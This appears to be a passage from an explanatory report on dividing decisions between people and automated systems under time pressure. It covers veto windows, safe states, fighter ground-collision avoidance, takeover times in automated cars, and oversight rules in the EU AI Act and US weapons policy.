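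Asking people for a first answer before they see the machine's advice takes extra seconds, and committing to an answer may also lead them to reject right advice as well as wrong advice. The results of Cao and colleagues suggest that this is especially likely when little time remains. A designer who asks for a first answer therefore has to reserve time after the advice appears. If a person has 60 seconds and gives a first answer after 50, the advice will probably make little difference.

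Advice can also come too late to matter, as it did for many of the trauma clinicians. A system could give its recommendation earlier, but it would have less information about the patient and might be wrong more often. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a system could instead show the team how likely a missing test result is to change the recommendation and how long the result will take. That would help the team decide whether to wait, which may be the hardest part of an urgent case.

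People who have been working under time pressure may keep hurrying when they turn to less urgent work. In the first alien experiment, people kept working quickly after the time limit was removed. If specialists do the same, a specialist who goes straight from an urgent stroke case to a complex review may give the review less thought than the five days allow. A department could test this by comparing reviews done just after emergencies with reviews done on quieter days.

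Most of these results come from online workers, and the drone study's participants were 24 years old on average. The tasks were unfamiliar, so experience was of little use, and nobody was hurt by wrong answers. Experts know more about what a wrong answer looks like, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. But the countdown still pushed the pathologists towards the AI's estimate, so expertise does not remove the effect. Expertise may also lead people to use good advice too little. Of the 35 trauma clinicians, 12 said they ignored the recommendations, although these were right more often than clinicians working without support.

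Laboratory experiments also leave out pressures that experts face at work. A pathologist usually hurries because samples are piling up, not because of a 10-second countdown. Trauma clinicians worried that rejecting a recommendation could cause distrust in the team or be used against them in court, and one surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in a real emergency. These pressures could make experts rely on advice more than they do in an experiment. To find out, a hospital would have to test its own staff at their real pace of work, with some wrong advice.

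Advice also saved little time. In the alien puzzles, hurried people took 44 seconds without advice and 41 seconds when they saw the advice first. The trauma clinicians decided no faster with support than without it. In both experiments, the advice improved people's answers rather than their speed. An imaging specialist who needs 25 minutes to read a stroke scan from home but has only 20 would probably still be late with a program's suggestion on the screen.

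## Choosing another arrangement when a person is too slow

If a person is too slow even with a machine's advice, the designer can sometimes speed them up another way, for example by paying an imaging specialist to stay in the hospital overnight. If that costs too much or still takes too long, the designer has four other options.

| Option | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| People set limits in advance and the machine acts within them | People who can foresee the cases well enough to write the limits | A case meets the limits but not the purpose behind them |
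| The machine acts unless a person stops it within a veto window | A window long enough to understand the case, and an action that still works when the window closes | Nobody is watching, or the person lets everything through |
| The process slows down until people can decide | Somebody with the power to slow it, and harm that doesn't grow in the meantime | People rush to act before the delay begins |
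| The system goes to a safe state | A condition the system can hold without further decisions | The condition is safe only for a while, or only for part of the system |

### Limits set in advance

Setting limits in advance lets people make the judgment while there is still time to think. In the imaging department, specialists could spend weeks agreeing on when a program may alert the stroke team by itself. They might require a clear image, an adult patient and a confidence score above 95 per cent. The program could then apply those conditions in seconds. The department would still need an arrangement for scans that don't meet them.

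Aegis, a US Navy system for defending ships, works partly in this way. Inagaki describes three modes. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In "automatic special" mode, the system prepares the weapon, but the operator has to press the fire button. In fully automated mode, the system defends the ship by itself, because an operator may not finish the necessary actions in time. A small set of rules determines how the system operates, so people make much of the decision before any missile is in the air.

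Such limits are easiest to write where few harmless things resemble the target. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that weapons which choose their own targets may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but opposes them in close combat on the ground, where a figure in a window could be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. In 2009 Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position, so Ramos authorised them to fire. The position was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded.

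A person made that mistake, so the incident is weak evidence that people judge better than machines in such conditions. Ramos thinks a machine that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped. But the incident shows how a limit on a machine can fail. A rule that let a machine fire only when three sources agreed would have seemed cautious but permitted the same attack.

### A veto window

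A veto window is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale. In a computer simulation, Inagaki and two colleagues compared levels 5, 6 and 7 for part of the emergency procedure after a steam generator tube breaks in a nuclear plant. Level 6 had the shortest expected completion time. Level 7, where the machine acts and then informs the operator, put the least mental load on the operator.

The person's window to intervene has to be long enough to use and short enough that the machine's action still works afterwards. Suppose the machine must finish acting within 60 seconds of an event and needs 10 seconds to act. The window can then last up to 50 seconds, which is enough for a person who needs 40 to notice, understand, decide and press the button. If the limit is only 30 seconds, the window shrinks to 20. The person can't press the button in time, so the machine in practice acts alone.

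A long veto window doesn't help if the supervisor has stopped paying attention. "Human operators are poor monitors," the engineering professor Amy Pritchett told Aerospace America, citing a 1951 National Research Council report. Pritchett complained that most automatic systems can't detect when they are reaching their limits and alert someone, so supervisors have to wait for something to go wrong. If a machine acts 50 times a day and is wrong once in 1,000 actions, its supervisor will see a mistake about once every 20 working days. A manager can test whether the veto still works by inserting wrong actions into a drill and counting how many the supervisor stops.

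### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Automatic action after a person has failed to respond has had its clearest success in fighter aircraft. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, are concentrating on a target or have fainted from the force of a tight turn. Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with the US Air Force and NASA to prevent these crashes, which account for 75 per cent of pilot deaths in the F-16, according to the company's *Auto GCAS*.

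The system compares the aircraft's position and performance with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it, but it doesn't need the pilot's approval or any other action, so it can work when the pilot is unconscious. In one recorded case, a student lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre and the system began to pull the aircraft up as the student came round.

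Inagaki places this kind of system at level 6. In the version he describes, the computer first warns the pilot to pull up, then takes over if the pilot does not respond strongly enough.

The system acts only at the last instant, to give the pilot as long as possible and avoid interrupting deliberate low flying. Suppose an aircraft 1,500 metres above the ground is descending at 150 metres a second and needs 600 metres to level out. The pilot has 6 seconds to start pulling up. If the system acted after 3 seconds, it would take over from pilots who were about to pull up themselves, and after 7 seconds it would be too late to avoid the ground. The designer can therefore build the time test into the machine, so that it takes control only when a person can no longer succeed.

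The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, most recently in July 2020, on F-16s that received the automatic ground collision avoidance system in 2014. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a later count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. These counts come from the organisations that developed the system, but they are more convincing than most claims about prevented accidents, because a pilot who had done nothing by the last possible moment would probably have crashed.

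Air Combat Command says test aircraft made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure before the Air Force adopted the system. At 95 per cent confidence, that record is consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in 550. Even at that rate, the system would be far more reliable than a pilot who is unconscious and cannot pull up.

Preventing collisions with the ground suits a machine because the terrain stays still and the map is accurate. Preventing collisions between two fighters is harder. The Air Force Research Laboratory had tested a system that could do this, but could not put the system into service because the aircraft lacked a suitable encrypted link for exchanging positions.

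### Slowing the process

Stock exchanges use trading halts to give people time to understand a sudden fall in prices. Computers can place orders in well under a thousandth of a second, so prices can collapse before anyone knows why. In the United States, all stock exchanges pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. They pause again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent they close for the day. The 15-minute pauses apply only until 3:25 p.m. The exchanges halted trading under these rules four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic.

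A trading halt has to cover the whole market, because otherwise sellers can move to an exchange that is still open. It can also cause the rush to sell that it was meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5 per cent and ended it for the day at 7 per cent. Because the two limits were so close, anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had reason to hurry. The market reached both limits on the rule's first day and again three days later, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the rule. Prices might have fallen anyway, so the episode doesn't prove that the halts caused the selling.

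Air traffic controllers in 1950 also used delay when they held aircraft in stacks near the airport. This works only if waiting does little harm. An aircraft can circle until its fuel runs low, but a stroke keeps damaging the brain while the patient waits for treatment.

A company can sometimes reduce the rate at which cases arrive, even if it can't allow more time for each one. Waymo did this when it paused its taxis before a storm. If the remote helpers in the earlier example can answer 40 requests a minute, the company could start taking cars off the road when requests reach 35 a minute, while the helpers can still handle the cars that remain.

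### A safe state

Putting a system into a safe state removes the deadline, at least for a time. Nuclear reactors have automatic systems that detect signs of danger, such as excessive power, and push control rods into the reactor within seconds to stop the chain reaction. In *機能配分*, Inagaki gives a similar task, stopping a system as soon as a particular signal arrives, as an example of work that the Fitts list assigns to machines.

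But just after shutdown, the fuel still produces about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full heat output, roughly 200 megawatts in a reactor designed for 3,000. After a day it produces about half a per cent, or 15 megawatts. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when an earthquake struck. The tsunami that followed knocked out most of the power for cooling, and the fuel in three reactors melted. Shutdown gives people time to act, but it is safe only while the cooling works.

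A state that is safe for one machine can also endanger the people around it. A driverless taxi that stops with its hazard lights on protects its passengers from a collision, but during the San Francisco power cut some stopped cars got in the way of emergency services. An aircraft in flight can't stop. Handing control back to a person isn't a safe state either, because that person must then decide what to do.

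### Acting at once or waiting for a person

A designer can calculate whether to let a machine act or make it wait. Suppose an alarm is true 90 per cent of the time, a missed event does 100 units of harm and a needless action does 20. A machine that acts on every alarm acts needlessly one time in ten, so it does an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2 units of harm per alarm.

If the machine waits for a person who is always right but answers in time with probability *q*, the average cost is

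0.9 × 100 × (1 − *q*) = 90(1 − *q*).

This is below 2 only if *q* is greater than about 0.978. A person who is late once in every 40 alarms is therefore too slow, even if they never make a mistake. A person who always answers in time would have to be right more than about 97.8 per cent of the time to do better than the machine.

The result reverses if only 10 per cent of alarms are true. Acting at once then has an average loss of 0.9 × 20 = 18, while waiting has an average loss of 10(1 − *q*), which can't exceed 10. Waiting is better even if nobody ever answers, which amounts to ignoring every alarm. Acting on every alarm becomes better than ignoring them all only when more than one in six is true.

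The same figures help in choosing between approval and a veto. The table assumes that a person who answers in time is always right, and that delaying the action until the window closes does no harm.

| Arrangement | Average cost if 90% of alarms are true | Average cost if 10% are true |
|---|---|---|
| The machine acts at once | 2 | 18 |
| The machine waits for approval | 90(1 − *q*) | 10(1 − *q*) |
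| The machine acts unless a person vetoes it | 2(1 − *q*) | 18(1 − *q*) |

If the person answers in time in 80 per cent of cases, the expected harm when most alarms are true is 18 with approval and 0.4 with a veto. When most alarms are false, it is 2 with approval and 3.6 with a veto. The designer should therefore choose the default that does less harm when nobody answers.

A veto window quickly loses its advantage over acting at once if the delay matters. If 90 per cent of alarms are true and a person answers half of the alarms in time, the window reduces the average loss by 1 unit per alarm. If the delay makes the action too late in more than one in 90 true events, the window increases the average loss instead.

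*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a more general version of this calculation. To decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures, the designer needs to know how often each misses a real failure, how often each raises a false alarm, and how likely a failure is before any alarm sounds. The designer also needs to estimate the benefit of right decisions and the loss from wrong ones.

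Designers can easily overlook how often real failures occur. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of real failures and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. If one check in 12 involves a real failure, 90 per cent of its alarms are true. If only one check in 1,000 does, about 9 per cent of them are true. Even if the consequences of an error are the same in both settings, the detector should act by itself in the first and wait for a person in the second.

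The losses are often harder to estimate than the probabilities, especially when they include deaths. de Winter and Dodou also warn that quantitative models of function allocation, including one for ground-collision avoidance, tend to apply only to narrow cases. A designer should check whether the answer changes when the estimates do. In the example, the loss from a needless action would have to be 900 instead of 20 before ignoring every alarm was as good as acting on them all, so a rough estimate is enough to rule out ignoring them.

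### An engine failure during take-off

The best choice can change within seconds. If an engine fails while an aircraft is accelerating along the runway, the pilot must either stop or continue the take-off. The standard rule depends on a speed called V1, which the crew works out for each flight from factors such as the aircraft's weight and the runway's length. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1. Once it reaches V1, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing, because there may not be enough runway left to stop.

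The rule is simple but hard to apply. According to Inagaki, pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop and, if so, begin slowing down. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Every year some pilots stop when they should have continued, and run off the end of the runway.

Inagaki modelled the expected loss from each decision after an alert, allowing for false alerts and for pilots who misunderstand the situation or hesitate. He proved that, under the model's assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the situation.

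The time test helps explain this result. Suppose the aircraft's speed rises by 2 metres a second every second. At 30 metres a second below V1, the pilot has 15 seconds before the aircraft reaches it, enough to look at the instruments. At 2 metres a second below V1, the pilot has one second. The pilot is as capable as before but has almost no time left, so the computer briefly takes authority.

Letting the pilot decide when to hand over that authority would help little, because the pilot is already too busy. Inagaki quotes Rouse's observation that a person with enough attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it. Some laboratory experiments support this. People benefited less from automation they had to switch on themselves when their workload could rise abruptly, and tired people were less likely to switch it on. In other experiments, leaving the choice to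 the person worked better, so whether the handover should be automatic probably depends on how suddenly the workload becomes too much.

A better display would also help. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it, so the pilot has to interpret it. Inagaki suggested showing "Go" or "Abort" instead. But when he and two colleagues tested the idea, decisions were less accurate with the new display alone than when authority could also pass to the computer.

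Inagaki noted in 2000 that pilots usually bear full responsibility for this decision. They might not welcome a machine that takes it from them. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (1999), Itoh, Inagaki and Moray considered such transfers of authority necessary for safety, but did not think it obvious that people would accept them.

### Deciding in advance whose instruction counts

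If a person and a machine can both give orders, someone must decide beforehand whose orders take priority. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft were heading towards each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision avoidance systems on the two aircraft signalled the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The cargo crew followed the system and the Russian crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided within a minute, killing all 71 people on board.

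Either plan would probably have worked if everybody had followed it. The controller intended one aircraft to descend while the other stayed level, but the systems instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. The controller couldn't see those instructions. The danger came from mixing the two plans, so comparing the controller's accuracy with the machine's would not have revealed it.

German investigators found that the rules about which instruction to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. A similar conflict between a controller and a collision avoidance system had nearly caused two Japanese airliners to collide the year before. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization made clear that pilots should follow the avoidance system even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. This priority makes sense because the systems on the two aircraft coordinate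 their instructions, and a crew has about five seconds to respond, which leaves no time to find out which instruction is right.

A person and a machine can also work directly against each other, even when what each is doing would make sense alone. Inagaki describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya, Japan. The pilot accidentally told the computer to abandon the landing and climb, then kept trying to land without properly cancelling the command. The computer treated the pilot's push on the controls as a disturbance and corrected for it, and the pilot pushed harder.

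The imaging department would face a small version of this problem if its program alerted the stroke team and the specialist at home then decided that the scan showed no stroke. The department could set a rule that the specialist may cancel the alert until treatment begins. The team would then know what to do without discussion, provided everyone had learned the rule before the first such call.

### Automatic response to cyberattacks

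In cyber defence, supporters of automatic action argue that attackers have already made human approval too slow. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief bases this argument on the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack. That average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The article cites projections that it will reach an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028.

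AI tools can now find flaws and write repairs for them, but many organisations still have a person review each repair before installing it. The article argues that, against an attacker whose software acts without waiting for approval, the delay from this review may decide which side wins. It limits the argument to certain urgent decisions and accepts that reviewers catch errors in some work. It also questions how much the review contributes, because a reviewer who repeats the machine's analysis gives up much of the time the machine saved, and one who doesn't may add very little.

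The figures are a strong reason to act quickly, but they measure the time until the first known attack on anyone. Most organisations will not be the first target, so the figures don't show how much time a particular defender has. An organisation may also be able to disconnect the vulnerable program until somebody has checked the repair.

An automatic defence can itself do damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many customers had to repair their machines by hand. Attackers can also trigger a defence deliberately. If a system blocks any address that appears to send hostile traffic, an attacker can forge traffic from a customer's address to get that customer blocked.

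The US military still requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety, under guidance in force since September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The guidance covers software development in general, so it does not settle how to respond to an attack already under way.

The disagreement is narrower if defenders consider each action separately. Suppose a successful attack does 100 units of harm. Disconnecting one laptop by mistake does 1 unit and is easy to reverse, so a machine should do it whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 1 per cent. If shutting down a hospital's network by mistake does 200 units, the chance of a real attack should be above about 67 per cent before anyone shuts it down, and a person may have good reason to look first. A company can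 install a software repair on a few computers and wait ten minutes before installing it on the rest. That is long enough to catch a repair that crashes the machines, without making every computer wait for a full review.

### What the law says about human intervention

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring and critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision, but the people responsible must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The article also calls for making them aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

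Oversight has to suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, the article requires, with some exceptions, that at least two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, any of the four options could in principle comply. The article sets no response time, but a developer would find it hard to call oversight effective if nobody could press the stop button before the harm occurred.

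An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The AI Act does not apply to systems built only for military use. In the United States, the main policy on such systems is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every shot. Weapons must also finish an attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. This rule combines limits set in advance with a safe state.

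The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve a weapon that can select and attack targets by itself, once before formal development and again before the military puts it into use. It exempts some urgent defences from this review, including systems that protect bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against attacks that are time-critical or too numerous to handle otherwise. These systems may target only equipment, such as incoming missiles, and an operator must be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. The requirement for human judgment still applies to exempt systems. Officials can also request a waiver of the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities.

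Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of such weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* objects that officials still apply the directive mainly to drones and munitions, although the decision to attack may be made in the software that gathers sensor data and assigns targets. If so, an operator who supervises only the munition may intervene after the most important choice has been made.

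In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security, so the 2023 wording may not last much beyond that deadline. Congress may also turn part of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, but neither phrase sets a minimum time for a person to intervene.

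## Handing control back to a person during an event

In a takeover, a person resumes control from a machine while an event is under way. Many systems depend on takeovers when the machine fails or reaches its limits. In theory, this fits the Fitts list, because the machine does the repetitive work and the person handles the cases that need judgment.

The psychologists who wrote the list urged "great caution" about relying on such takeovers. De Winter and Dodou point out that the psychologists also wrote that a controller can't make intelligent decisions in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and shortly before. They therefore wanted people in the future system to have active tasks to keep them alert and up to date.

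### The hardest moments and the least practice

Thirty-two years later, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote *Ironies of Automation*, which explained in detail why takeovers go wrong, mainly in the context of industrial plants. Under leftover allocation, operators usually still have to cope with the plant when the automation fails.

An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine run the plant may perform like a beginner. The machine usually hands over control because something is wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual.

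The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its condition. An operator who has to take over at once doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Expecting people to watch the machine more closely is unrealistic, because experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Some managers made operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

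More reliable machines make handing back control harder in one respect, because operators get less practice at taking over. If a machine fails once in 1,000 hours and an operator works 1,600 hours a year, the operator handles a failure about every seven and a half months. If the machine were ten times as reliable, the operator would handle one about every six years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training.

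A more reliable machine can reduce accidents even if operators become worse at handling its failures. If a plant has ten failures a year and operators handle 95 per cent of them, it has an accident every two years on average. If a better machine cuts this to one failure a year and operators handle only 70 per cent, the plant has an accident about every three years. But a designer who assumed that operators would still handle 95 per cent would expect one every 20 years.

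### The steps of a takeover

A person who takes over has to notice the alert, turn their attention to the task, understand the situation, choose an action, carry it out and bring the system back under stable control. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, timed several of these steps on a test track in Sweden. Participants believed the car was driving itself, but a hidden driver in the back seat controlled it. They could read or use a phone or tablet. After 30 minutes, the car signalled them to take over, either 9 or 18 seconds before it would reach a stationary dummy car. A vehicle in front hid the dummy until about 3 seconds before they would reach it.

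| Step | Average time after a request at 9 seconds | Average time after a request at 18 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the car's display | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Puts a hand on the wheel | 2.7 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| Looks at the road ahead | 3.4 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| Switches off the automation | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Starts to watch the road without looking away again | 5.7 seconds | 9.3 seconds |

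On average, drivers put a hand on the wheel sooner than they looked at the road. Reaching for the wheel is quick because it requires no knowledge of the traffic. A driver deciding between braking and changing lanes has to know what is ahead and whether the next lane is free, which can take several glances. A car that treats hands on the wheel as proof of readiness may therefore return control to a driver who doesn't yet know what is happening.

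Some people take much longer than average. One participant had both feet up on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook. Two others failed to switch off the automation on the first attempt because they missed the buttons or did not hold them for the required 0.6 seconds. A simpler control could remove that last delay, but might make it easier to switch off the automation by accident.

Drivers also need time after taking control. *A method to assess the safety implications of authority transitions* criticises the usual measure of takeover time for leaving out the time needed to carry out the manoeuvre. At the speed in the earlier crate example, a driver who takes control 3 seconds before reaching an obstacle has to start braking within about 1.5 seconds. After a takeover, drivers can need at least 15 seconds before they watch the road as much as they do in ordinary driving.

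### What makes takeovers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of evidence, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a request or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average takeover took 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

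The table shows the average difference when researchers changed one condition and kept the others the same.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with being alert | 1.19 seconds slower* |
| Other traffic present | 0.49 seconds slower* |
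| Doing a visual task without holding a device | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster* |
| A request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| A request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one | 1.41 seconds faster* |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers take longer when they can, so the first row doesn't mean that extra time makes them less able to respond. The slowest average, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In a review that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, each additional second available added only about 0.27 seconds to the takeover. At that rate, a driver given 5 more seconds would take over about 1.4 seconds later and have about 3.6 more seconds to deal with the hazard. But most studies in that review gave short warnings, so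 the rate may not hold for long ones.

A designer should not use 2.72 seconds as the time a driver needs to take over, because it is an average of averages. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that individual drivers could take much longer and that the collisions come from these outliers. Takeover times also tended to vary more in conditions with slower averages. Almost all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. Takeover time also does not measure how well somebody drives afterwards, so a short time may reflect a quick, bad decision.

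Other studies support some of these factors but report effects of different sizes. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) found, in 753 simulated takeovers, that available time, traffic density and repetition strongly affected how well people took over, while the driver's age mattered little. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a newer review of 51 studies, estimates that alerts cut takeover time by 64.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found a reduction of 0.58 seconds, which is closer to a fifth of the average takeover time.

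### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

The times in these studies describe people who realised they had to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when drivers supervise a very reliable car that does not ask them to take over. On a test track, the car steered and controlled its speed for 30 minutes while the driver watched. Then the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the test car did not respond to.

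Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and some drivers also received reminders when they stopped paying attention. The reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel but did not prevent the crashes. Drivers received no collision warning before the object appeared. Those who crashed had expected the car to act, and realised too late or not at all that they had to act themselves. All of them had reported high trust in the car.

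Pipkorn and colleagues used almost the same event in their takeover experiment, and none of the 33 drivers who received a request crashed. Their drivers were free to look away from the road, while those in the earlier experiment had to watch it. Pipkorn's drivers probably did better because the request made clear whose job it was to avoid the obstacle. With only 33 drivers, the result is consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 9 per cent, but that is well below the 28 per cent in the earlier experiment. The participants were all Volvo employees who had practised the handover that day, so other drivers might do worse.

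A short experiment may also miss how supervision changes as people get used to a system. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020) reports that a US insurers' institute studied drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist, which helps with steering and speed. After a month, the drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They still needed to pay as much attention as before, but they had probably seen the system work well many times.

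### The ten-second transition

Engineers grade driving automation by level. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but has to take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car can drive without human supervision in the conditions its makers specify.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets requirements for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. When the car meets something it can't handle, such as missing lane markings, it prompts the driver to take over and keeps driving. It must make the prompt more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts slowing to a stop, but normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the prompt begins.

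The regulation requires the car to stop before a planned event, such as its motorway exit, even if the driver never responds, so the ten seconds are not a deadline for the driver to save the car. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the usual limit for such a stop, it needs another 163 metres. It should therefore issue the takeover request at least 524 metres before the event.

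If a crate falls from a lorry 60 metres ahead, there is no time to hand control back to the driver. The regulation makes the car responsible for emergency braking or swerving while the system is active, and leaves what comes afterwards to the driver.

The car must also check that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking and head movements. It can rely on signs up to 30 seconds old, then warn the driver for up to 15 seconds before it asks for a takeover. A driver who falls asleep could therefore be unavailable for about 55 seconds before the car begins to stop. This is acceptable only if the car can drive safely during that time.

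Ten seconds should be enough for most drivers to get their hands on the wheel and switch off the automation. It leaves less margin for understanding the traffic, because drivers given the 18-second request took 9.3 seconds on average before they watched the road continuously. The arrangement also has gaps. After a severe fault, the car may start to stop at once and may no longer be able to meet all the safety requirements. A car that doesn't detect its own mistake won't request a takeover. If the car can't change lanes, it may stop in the middle of a motorway.

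### What happened to the cars that use it

Few drivers ever used such systems, and in 2026 the main European carmakers that sold them, Mercedes and BMW, retreated. BMW had charged 6,000 euros for its Level 3 option, which worked at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It decided to drop the option from the 7 Series because of limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes both companies' decisions to the high cost of a technology that drivers could use in only a few situations.

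Mercedes' technology chief, Jörg Burzer, later said that the company had moved too early. According to Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, it now plans to skip Level 3 and go to Level 4, which Burzer doesn't expect in a production Mercedes until after 2030. A higher speed limit might have made the systems more useful, but S&P Global (2026) reports that only a few countries, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, had adopted the 130 km/h version of the regulation. It adds that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3, which gives companies a reason to prefer Level 2.

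These are commercial reasons, so the retreat is not evidence that the ten-second transition was unsafe. But the replacement depends more on the driver. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* reports that the new American system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 85 miles an hour on some highways, as long as they keep watching the road. CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving* reports that Mercedes also received German approval in November 2026 for a system that helps a supervising driver through a whole journey.

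A driver supervising a reliable car on a commute is in much the same position as the drivers in the experiment by Victor and colleagues. The new cars have more sensors and may brake for obstacles that the test car did not, so their crash rate could be much lower. But if the car misses something, the driver may have 3 seconds to react and get no request to take over.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge argued that people lose skills they no longer use, but did not measure the loss. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues measured it in experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI in colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. After the centres introduced it, the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

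In the three months before they began using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months afterwards, the figure was 22.4 per cent among patients they examined without the AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. A hospital where the AI nearly always works may still find more adenomas overall. But if it relies on doctors when the AI is down, it should plan for the possibility that they will do worse than before they had it.

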